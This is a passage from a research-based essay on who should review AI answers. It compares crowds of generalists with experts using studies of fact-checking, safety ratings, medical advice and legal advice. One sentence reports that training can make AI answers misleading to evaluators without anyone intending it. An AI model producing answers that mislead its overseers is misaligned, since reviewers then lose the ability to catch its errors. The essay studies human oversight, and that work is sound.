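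The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, and all three put an article in the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", only 49% of the time. When the laypeople knew the publisher, the average rating of eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Allen and colleagues estimated that a crowd of ten would cost about 90 cents per article.

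This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them and so is easier to correlate with. If the fact-checkers' errors are independent and equally large, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies one of about 0.57 with a typical individual. That would put the crowd slightly behind a professional, which is still remarkable for 90 cents.

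When a crowd of 26 people who saw the publisher's name rated two articles, one that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, it rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when all three fact-checkers agreed on the category and under 80% when they didn't. So the crowd was least useful on the articles where a platform would most want a second opinion.

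Allen and colleagues also compared the whole crowd with the half that scored higher on political knowledge or on a test of analytical thinking. Using only the higher-scoring half roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers, but it no longer made a significant difference once the crowd had 26 members. The weaker raters' mistakes were scattered enough to cancel out. However, Allen and colleagues balanced the crowds between Democrats and Republicans rather than drawing them purely at random, so that opposite political leanings would offset each other instead of adding to b.

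Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* raises a problem that balancing can't solve. The title refers to a famous example of crowd wisdom, in which visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was close to the truth. Nobody had disguised the ox's weight, but people write false stories to fool readers. Wen and colleagues found that training can make AI answers misleading in a similar way, without anyone intending it. The resulting errors don't average out, because they move the whole crowd in the same direction.

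### Can a random group beat a group of the best?

In the arguments so far, the crowd makes up for weaker members by having more of them. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that a group of problem solvers drawn at random can do better than a group of the same size made up of the best individuals.

Their simulation has 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a high one. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the points 1, 4 and 11 places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads higher. The next solver continues from there, and the group stops only when no member can find a higher value. Averaged over 50 trials, the ten best individuals reached 92.56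 as a group and ten random ones reached 94.53. When steps could be up to 20 places long, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08.

A group of the best individual solvers does worse than a random group because its members are too similar. In one run of a later replication, each of the nine best solvers had both 4 and 12 among its three steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. A random group has a wider variety of steps, so when one member gets stuck, another can usually move on.

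Hong and Page also proved that, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger draw. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver can always find the best solution alone, that every solution except the best can be improved by some solver, and that there is a single best solver.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because a solver may then move from one to the other without improving anything. Ruling out ties fixes this, and Thompson uses a die to show why the corrected theorem is trivial. Each face stands for one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution.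 In 10,000 throws the best solver will come up more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of one solver, who sometimes fails. The random group wins because it contains every solver, but no employer or AI developer chooses between fifty different people and fifty copies of one person.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its explanation. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the result illustrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than the benefits of diversity.

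*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) defends the simulation against Thompson but not the lesson many readers took from it. In its replication, a random group beat the best individuals in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, and some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. But the values on the circle are random, so doing well on one circle gives a solver no advantage on the next, and Grim and colleagues call such solvers lucky rather than expert. When they made neighbouring points similar in value, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of the best performers typically won. Random groups regained the lead when there were many more step lengths available. An earlier version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, also reports that mixed groups of experts and random members did especially well when all members searched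 at the same time instead of taking turns.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when. Applying the model to AI oversight raises a further difficulty, because every solver in it sees the true value of each point it looks at, while a generalist who reads two answers about lisinopril doesn't see how good each one is. The model suits grading much less than it suits a search for failures that anyone would recognise on sight, such as a chatbot giving bomb-making instructions. A varied group may try more ways of provoking such failures.

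### Questions of value

The averaging formula assumes that an answer has one true score, T. This is reasonable for a drug dose, but people can disagree about whether a joke is cruel without any of them being wrong. If T differs between two groups of users, averaging over both produces a score that fits neither, while sampling only one group gives the developer the wrong score for the other.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) sets out to measure such differences, using 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After careless raters were removed, 104 remained, all in the United States and spread across ethnic groups, ages and genders. Each of them judged all 350 conversations. A safety specialist at the company also labelled every conversation, and five others checked each label.

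The specialists and the majority of the crowd disagreed about 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in only 4% the crowd said unsafe and the specialists said safe. The specialists write the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed violations that others missed, or they may have had a stricter idea of safety than the public. We can't tell which from the labels, because on this kind of question the specialists' label is a reference answer only if the developer decides to treat it as one.

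The crowd raters also disagreed among themselves. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from the same data in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. A developer who went by the majority of three raters would flag the conversation about 30% of the time with White raters and nearly 80% of the time with Black raters. Homan and colleagues picked this example because it is striking, and the groups are small, but it shows that a verdict about a chatbot can depend on who was in the pool.

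Newer and larger studies confirm that group differences exist, though most are smaller. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, with 20 to 30 people rating each image. A random woman's harm score was higher than a random man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Between Black and White raters, the probability was 0.57. In simulations, five-person panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else passed.

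Rastogi and colleagues also compared this crowd with raters trained in safety policy. The trained raters were more lenient, especially on images that showed bias or stereotypes. The choice of images made them look more lenient, because the researchers prioritized images that the original submitter had called unsafe and most of the trained raters had called safe. But the researchers applied the same rule to violent and sexual images, where the trained raters missed less, so it doesn't easily explain the larger gap on bias. They didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the policy or the raters themselves caused the gap.

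Where raters come from matters, as well as their ethnicity, age and gender. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of them, a rater's cultural zone, such as Latin America, helped to predict the ratings after allowing for demographics. They estimate that developers who ignored culture would wrongly label roughly 10% of the items safe. But cultural zone alone accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, and demographics for about the same. Most of the variation is between individuals within a group, so a developer that recruits one person from each group will miss most of it.

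Some judgements hardly vary between demographic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people which of two actions was preferable in everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each dilemma. Every demographic group recorded favoured actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. Such averages can match even when groups disagree about particular dilemmas, and the paper recommends including a wider range of cultures. Still, a developer would benefit from checking whether a question divides people before paying for a representative panel.

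Random assignment produces representative judgements only if the pool is representative, and people who sign up for online piecework are not a representative sample of humanity. Small panels also miss groups by chance. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, a random panel of five will include none of its members 59% of the time. A developer can fix this by drawing separately from each group. Even then, a majority vote will pass an answer that only members of the small group find threatening, so the developer also has to look at how each group voted.

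### Keeping the choice out of anyone's hands

The third reason for a lottery is that it makes reviews harder to manipulate, whether the question is one of fact or value. Allen and colleagues point out that organised groups can flood a platform with false complaints when users choose what to report, but have little chance to gather on one article when the platform invites people at random. If attackers made up 20% of a large pool, they would hold a majority on a random panel of 11 only about 1% of the time. Random selection also stops a developer from picking a reviewer it expects to be lenient, although the developer still decides who is in the pool.

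### Giving generalists better help

The main weakness of a broad pool is that its members may all miss the same error. AI debate might help them see it. The earlier results for assisted judges were mixed, but people who judged a debate corrected themselves.

If debate works, it could make a panel of generalists more accurate than an expert. In the invented example, ten generalists with r at 0.3 had an error of 0.92, against the expert's 0.40. If a debate halved each generalist's spread from 1.5 to 0.75 and changed nothing else, the panel's error would fall to 0.30. But ten people who read the same debate may all fall for the same clever argument. If that raised r to 0.8, their error would be 0.55, and the expert would again be the better choice. A developer could reduce this risk by running a separate debate for each reviewer, but that wouldn't help if the debating systems had all learned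 the same mistake.

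## Medicine: who notices a dangerous answer

A panel of generalists can replace a pharmacist only if enough of its members can see what is wrong with an answer about lisinopril. Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have measured this directly, by asking people with no clinical training, doctors from other specialties and specialists in the relevant area to judge medical advice and images.

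### Wrong answers that readers accepted

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody said no and at most two said maybe, and as low accuracy if most of the four said maybe or no. Of the AI answers, 56% were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy.

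Three groups of about 100 people from an online panel then judged ten answers each, from a set of 30 by doctors, 30 accurate ones by the AI and 30 inaccurate ones by the AI. The first group tried to guess who had written each answer and was right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. These people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The second group rated the answers without knowing the source:

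| Rating by lay readers | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure, but the gap is too small to be much use as a check. Suppose 44% of a batch of answers are bad, and a reader passes 95% of the good ones and 87% of the bad ones. The reader's approval lowers the chance that an answer is bad only from 44% to about 42%. A majority vote would pass nearly everything. A developer might learn more by counting the few readers who object, since bad answers drew more than twice as many objections as good ones.

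One question shows why the errors are hard to see. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drain. GPT-3 answered that surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". That answer sounds sensibly cautious to someone who doesn't know where the air comes from.

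The doctors' low scores are less surprising given that their answers were short forum posts, some full of typing errors, which readers found harder to understand than the AI's. Three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to class an answer as "low accuracy", so some of the answers that readers accepted may have been doubtful rather than dangerous.

The physicians were also biased against the AI. Three of the four who had sorted the AI's answers also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which were which, and they gave the AI significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. A difference in strictness between the two groups wouldn't explain this, because a stricter group would have marked the doctors down as well. The bias weakens the main result a little, because the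 physicians who decided which answers were inaccurate knew that an AI had written them.

Hiding the source may not fully solve this problem, because a specialist who recognises an AI's style can still mark its answer down for being from an AI. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians correctly identified the source of 72% of the AI's answers and 78% of the clinicians' answers to questions about radiation oncology.

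GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a 2026 study from Kenya, the models' average ratings for following medical guidelines ranged from 4.25 to 4.72, while clinicians averaged 2.86. The models also scored higher on accuracy and on avoiding harm. Lay readers may well still have difficulty telling answers apart. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The laypeople gave all three similar, favourable ratings. For ChatGPT, laypeople found answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence, and for Gemini, lay trust did rise with the physicians' accuracy ratings.

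Letting lay reviewers consult a chatbot might not help much either. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that could use any source.

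### Wrong answers that readers noticed

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, had a more encouraging result. They showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about five common problems. Ten answers were accurate, and between 62% and 87% of people agreed that they were. This is how people responded to the five inaccurate ones:

| Inaccurate answer about | Disagreed that it was accurate | Neutral | Agreed that it was accurate |
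|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

On average, people trusted inaccurate answers about two points less than accurate ones on a seven-point scale. They did far better than Shekar's readers, and much of the difference is probably due to how the two studies obtained their wrong answers. Shekar's came from GPT-3's mistakes on real questions. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers, and some were crude. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and a reader doesn't need medical training to distrust the word "never". The headache answer suggested eye strain or dehydration, which many people would guess themselves, and more than a third of readers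 accepted it.

The order of the answers also helped people spot the inaccurate ones, because each came straight after an accurate answer about the same problem. For example, people read that chest pain could be a heart attack and that they should call emergency services just before they saw the inaccurate answer about it. A reviewer who grades a single answer doesn't have an accurate one to compare it with. The study also has a weaker standard of accuracy than Shekar's, because the researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician.

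Pooling votes would widen the gap between the easy and hard cases. Among people who took a side, 87% rejected the heartburn answer and 54% rejected the headache answer. If 11 such people voted independently, the majority would almost always reject the heartburn answer but would reject the headache answer only about 60% of the time.

Neither an answer's tone nor a disclaimer reliably made people more careful. They thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it hedged, and disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether they would seek a second opinion. People who felt confident about understanding health information trusted the answers about as much as everyone else, but the analysis didn't test whether this group was better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

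Both studies mostly concern what an answer says, but omissions can be just as dangerous. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that an answer can describe a drug's benefits correctly but omit a dangerous interaction, and a patient will see no sign that anything is missing. For example, an answer about lisinopril might give the right dose but fail to mention kidney disease. LLM judges were little or no better than chance at separating complete answers from incomplete ones. Clinicians using them to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers.

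### Agreement that looks like support

In emotional support, a faulty answer can seem kind. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored how much each answer soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation, and endorsed the writer's own interpretation. "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement, because the model has heard only one side and presents a guess about other people's motives as fact.

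Both roles made the answers more soothing. Compared with answers given without special instructions, the therapist's contained more reframing and less endorsement, while the friend's did the opposite. The friend presented guesses about motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist.

Lay readers' ratings didn't reflect this difference. When 94 American adults rated a sample of the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the plain version 2.73. Neither these scores nor ratings of how desirable the answers were differed significantly. A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would have no signal to discourage endorsement.

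The same lay readers also looked for each behaviour directly, and Chi and colleagues compared their majority verdicts with those of two clinically trained raters. Both trained raters marked 30 endorsements, where an answer contained an unsupported judgement about someone else, and the lay majority found 18 of them (60%). The lay majority found 86% of the cases that both trained raters had marked as soothing, but it also saw soothing in 41% of the cases where both said there was none.

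The trained raters also had trouble judging endorsement. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.80 on soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement. The average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating at 0.41, though comparing averages overstates the lay readers' agreement. The two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65, using criteria the researchers developed with a clinical psychologist. For this fault, an expert may contribute more by writing the criteria than by reading every answer. However, endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated badly may need to hear it. Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to people who received such answers.

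### Doctors outside their specialty

A developer that hires doctors as reviewers also has to choose their specialty. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested how much specialty matters when a doctor reviews someone else's conclusion, much as an AI reviewer does. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the doctors were told that the suggestions came from an AI system and the other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

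The radiologists were better at recognising bad advice. They rated wrong suggestions about a full point lower than right ones, while the other doctors rated them only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists were also less likely to be misled:

| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times | 28% | 42% |

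The remaining doctors got one of the two right. Overall, radiologists overcame the bad advice about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 38% of the time, so specialist training helped, but specialists still often made mistakes. Wrong suggestions were especially harmful on X-rays where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Readers often miss problems in those places, so a reviewer has to know to look there.

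Gaube and colleagues describe some doctors as consistently susceptible to bad advice, but two X-rays are too few to show this. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each one right, a quarter would get both right and a quarter both wrong, which is close to what happened. A developer who wanted to find the sceptical doctors would need to test them on many more cases.

Like Shekar's physicians, the radiologists rated suggestions lower when they believed an AI had made them. The other doctors' ratings showed no significant difference. Yet the label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists followed the AI's advice about as often despite rating it lower. A reviewer's stated distrust of AI is therefore poor evidence of careful checking. Having reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's might help, since Gaube and colleagues suspect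 that a suggested diagnosis leads doctors to look for evidence that supports it.

A second experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave 222 doctors only correct suggestions. Some of the X-rays had a mark showing where the problem was. The mark improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine doctors by 5.7%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. Because the two gains are close, the experiment is weak evidence that non-radiologists benefit more from the mark.

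The bigger limitation for oversight is that every suggestion was correct. A mark could direct a doctor to a harmless shadow as easily as to a real fracture. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was wrong. This time the radiologists did not rate AI advice lower, and they were more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI.

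Experience also has an uneven effect on checking written advice. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* had evaluators at three levels of experience compare answers by physicians and by ChatGPT to 70 questions about medicines. Evaluators at all three levels preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert also found errors in 17% of the physicians' answers, about three times as many as the beginner did. A beginner could establish which source was better, but the developer would have needed the expert to list what to fix. The advanced evaluator found errors in fewer of the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, so more experience may not always mean finding more errors, although differences between individuals could easily explain this result.

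### Pooled readings that matched a specialist

The best evidence against relying on a single matched expert comes from medical diagnosis. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three. On 166 cases in their own field, specialists were right 66.3% of the time, and individuals from other fields were right 63.9% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Combining the lists of two people from outside the field raised accuracy to 77.7%, and combining nine raised it to 85.5%.

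A later study used 1,333 cases from the same platform and combined the diagnoses automatically. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, accuracy rose from 46% for one diagnostician to 76% for ten. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) also found benefits from pooling the readings of chiropractors and radiologists who looked for abnormalities in lower-back images.

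Some of the successful crowds had even less training. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) reanalysed data that Duhaime and colleagues had collected through an app run by Centaur Labs, a medical labelling company. The 315 participants sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types, such as melanoma and ordinary moles. They took 8.5 seconds per photograph on average and competed for daily prizes of up to $40.

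A single answer was right 56.9% of the time. The most common answer among eight people was right 74.9% of the time, about the same as the 74.7% an individual dermatologist scored in earlier research. Using all 21 to 25 answers per photograph raised accuracy to 78.2%. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) also found that eight non-experts could match an average expert.

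Overall accuracy makes the task look easier than it was, because 60% of the test photographs showed ordinary moles. Someone who called everything a mole would have beaten the typical single answer. Hasan and colleagues therefore also averaged the accuracy for each of the seven types, which gave rare types the same weight as moles. On this measure, accuracy still rose from 53.9% with one answer to 78.2% with the whole crowd. Using only the answer from the person with the best training record for each photograph gave 69.0%, so relying on the single best performer would have lowered accuracy on the rarer types. The top 11 together scored 79.6%, slightly better than the whole crowd.

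Pooling judgments doesn't always beat the best individual. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors. Combined diagnoses were better than those of the group's best doctor only when the members were about equally accurate, and when their skills differed too much, it was better to follow the best doctor. A developer who adds many weak reviewers to one good pharmacist and gives them all an equal vote could end up with worse decisions.

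The crowds in these studies also differ from the readers who accepted GPT-3's wrong answers. More than half of the app's participants were medical students, although most had no experience of dermatology. Three out of four photographs came from a training set, and the app told people immediately whether they had classified those correctly. Sixty people supplied 77% of the answers, and those who answered more often tended to be more accurate. By the end, much of the crowd consisted of amateurs who had practised on hundreds of photographs with feedback.

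A fixed set of answers also helps because it spreads people's mistakes over several options. Suppose that each of 25 people has a 40% chance of choosing the right type of lesion and a 10% chance of choosing each of the other six. The right type will get the most votes about 95% of the time, even though most people are wrong. If the same people had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", still with a 40% chance of being right, all the mistakes would fall on one option, and the majority would be right only about 15% of the time. People on the app confused moles with melanoma far more often than with some other types, so their mistakes were less evenly spread than in this example, but they were spread widely enough for pooling to work.

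Pooling can work without a fixed list of diagnoses, since the teaching cases had none. But everyone in those cases was trying to name a diagnosis, so it was possible to count how many people had named the same one. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* notes that little research has been done on pooling when there are so many possible diagnoses, and that in the 2019 study a person had to match the different wordings by hand.

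Reviewing a chatbot's advice is a different job. The answer is often persuasive, and the reviewer has to notice a wrong number or a missing warning that nobody has pointed out. Averaging patients' judgments wouldn't reveal a missing warning about kidney disease, because few patients would think to ask about it. Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. A laboratory can confirm or rule out skin cancer by examining the tissue, but usually nobody checks what happened to a person who took a chatbot's advice.

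A developer could help generalist reviewers notice dangerous answers by having a pharmacist prepare several hundred answers with known faults for them to practise on with immediate feedback. It could also replace the overall verdict with specific questions, such as whether the answer mentions kidney disease. Generalists would probably get much better at catching the faults the pharmacist had included, but they would still be likely to miss a drug interaction that the pharmacist hadn't thought of.

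## Law: what lawyers' judgement adds

Many legal questions have no equivalent of the laboratory test that settles whether a mole was cancerous. Two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about a new kind of case and both do good work. Other legal questions, such as what a statute says, do have right answers, and someone could lose a home or a driving licence because of a confident mistake about one. A developer that hires lawyers as reviewers is paying for both their knowledge of the law and their sense of what makes a legal argument good.

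### Advice that lay readers would act on

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, ran three experiments with 288 members of the public. They used 18 short problems in British traffic, planning and property law, such as a landlord threatening to evict a tenant for keeping a dog. ChatGPT answered all 18, and so did three lawyers, each in their own specialty. In the first two experiments, people rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice:

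| Experiment | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know who had written the advice, they were slightly but significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on lawyers'. When they did know, the difference was not significant. In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell the two sources apart. If shown one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

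Schneiders and colleagues measured people's willingness to act on the advice but did not check its accuracy. One question shows why people might be willing to act on inaccurate advice. A man had received a ticket under what his child called "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained that the section prohibited obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably cited section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of local traffic orders. The lawyer also pointed out that the question didn't make clear whether the father had been driving a car. A reader without legal training could easily find ChatGPT's answer more helpful because it raises no doubts about the question.

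ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers rarely give advice in a single paragraph, so the format may have put the lawyers at a disadvantage.

### Professors who preferred the AI's answers

Lawyers' judgements of a document also depend on who they think wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024), 75 lawyers and law students evaluated the correctness and language of legal documents, and clearly preferred those they believed a person had written. A fair comparison between lawyers and AI therefore has to hide whether a person or an AI wrote each document.

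In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professors who teach contract law from the same casebook to judge answers from colleagues and AI systems without knowing which was which. The professors supplied questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then tries to revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway there. Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student.

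The AI answers won about 75% of their comparisons with professors' answers, and each of the 16 judges chose the AI at least 56% of the time. Judges could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. On average they flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers and 12.1% of the professors', but the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%. All 16 were matched experts by any credential, so a developer that picks qualified lawyers at random can't assume that they will all do equally good work.

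The researchers asked the professors to answer as they would after class, taking no more than three minutes and avoiding research if possible, so the professors were not trying to write their best answers. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and those from top-ranked law schools were overrepresented.

Salinas and colleagues tested whether the judges were applying a shared professional standard or just generally liked the AI's answers. For each pair of answers that at least two judges had seen, they calculated how often two judges agreed. They compared this with a minimum, |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the AI. Agreement was well above the minimum, which they took as evidence of a shared standard.

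But agreement can never fall below this minimum, even if the judges share no standard. If four judges split two against two, two of the six possible pairs agree, so the observed agreement is 33% and the minimum is zero. If all four make the same choice, both figures are 100%. The gap between the figures is therefore widest when the judges are most divided.

A more demanding comparison is with two judges who each choose the AI's answer 75% of the time regardless of content. They would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The professors agreed about 77% of the time on questions of policy, 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 65% on hypothetical cases and explanations of doctrine. This is fairly good evidence of a shared standard for policy questions but weak evidence for the rest. The professors also tended to choose a colleague's answer more often when other judges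 had favoured that colleague, which also suggests that they valued some of the same things.

Salinas and colleagues also considered whether the AI's answers might satisfy a typical professor but contain flaws that the best ones would notice. They measured each professor's strength by how often that professor's own answers had won. Stronger professors were no more likely than weaker ones to choose the human answer, and they conclude that the AI's answers had broad appeal. But with only 16 professors judging, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, and writing a good answer in three minutes may have little to do with reading someone else's carefully. Even the weakest of these professors knew far more contract law than a generalist reviewer, and the study had no generalists to compare them with.

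The professors' preferences also can't show that the AI stated the law correctly. Judges were asked to consider accuracy, clarity and usefulness, but each recorded only one overall choice, which took about 45 seconds in trials. An answer could win because it was clearer than a rival that made the same mistake. Longer answers also won more often. Length and six other features of style didn't fully account for the AI's advantage, but the rest could come from persuasive reasoning or from correct law. Agreement between the judges doesn't establish correctness either. To measure it, someone would have had to mark the answers to the 24 questions that the professors had labelled as having a clear answer.

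Developers may not need many experts to predict preferences like these. An LLM judge, Llama-4 Maverick, agreed with the majority of the other professors about as often as the most typical professor did. Salinas and colleagues then used it to rank newer systems, and it placed every AI system above the professors. The judge predicts which answer professors would prefer, not whether that answer is right, and the professors' own choices have the same limitation.

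### Scoring drafts or choosing between them

Salinas and colleagues used comparisons because they thought that quality in law would be hard to capture in a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tests that assumption. In it, 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience reviewed AI drafts for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as outlining a reply brief. On one task, an attorney scored three drafts against a rubric written by other legal experts. On the next, the attorney compared three drafts two at a time. Each attorney used both methods, but never on the same task.

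To test the methods, the researchers needed drafts whose quality they knew in advance. For every task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 drafts at each of three levels. The instruction set six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 compare drafts from neighbouring levels, and it chose the higher-level draft slightly more than two-thirds of the time.

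For each task, the researchers used the attorneys' judgements to rank the three levels, once from rubrics and once from comparisons. They averaged the rubric scores, and turned the comparisons into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each ranking and the intended order. The correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random rankings average zero. Across the 30 tasks, the average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 for a rubric.

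These correlations describe pooled judgements, and individual ones were much less reliable. In a single comparison, attorneys chose the higher-level draft 66.9% of the time. The higher-level draft got the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, probably because many criteria didn't distinguish between levels. When drafts from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same number of points about three-quarters of the time.

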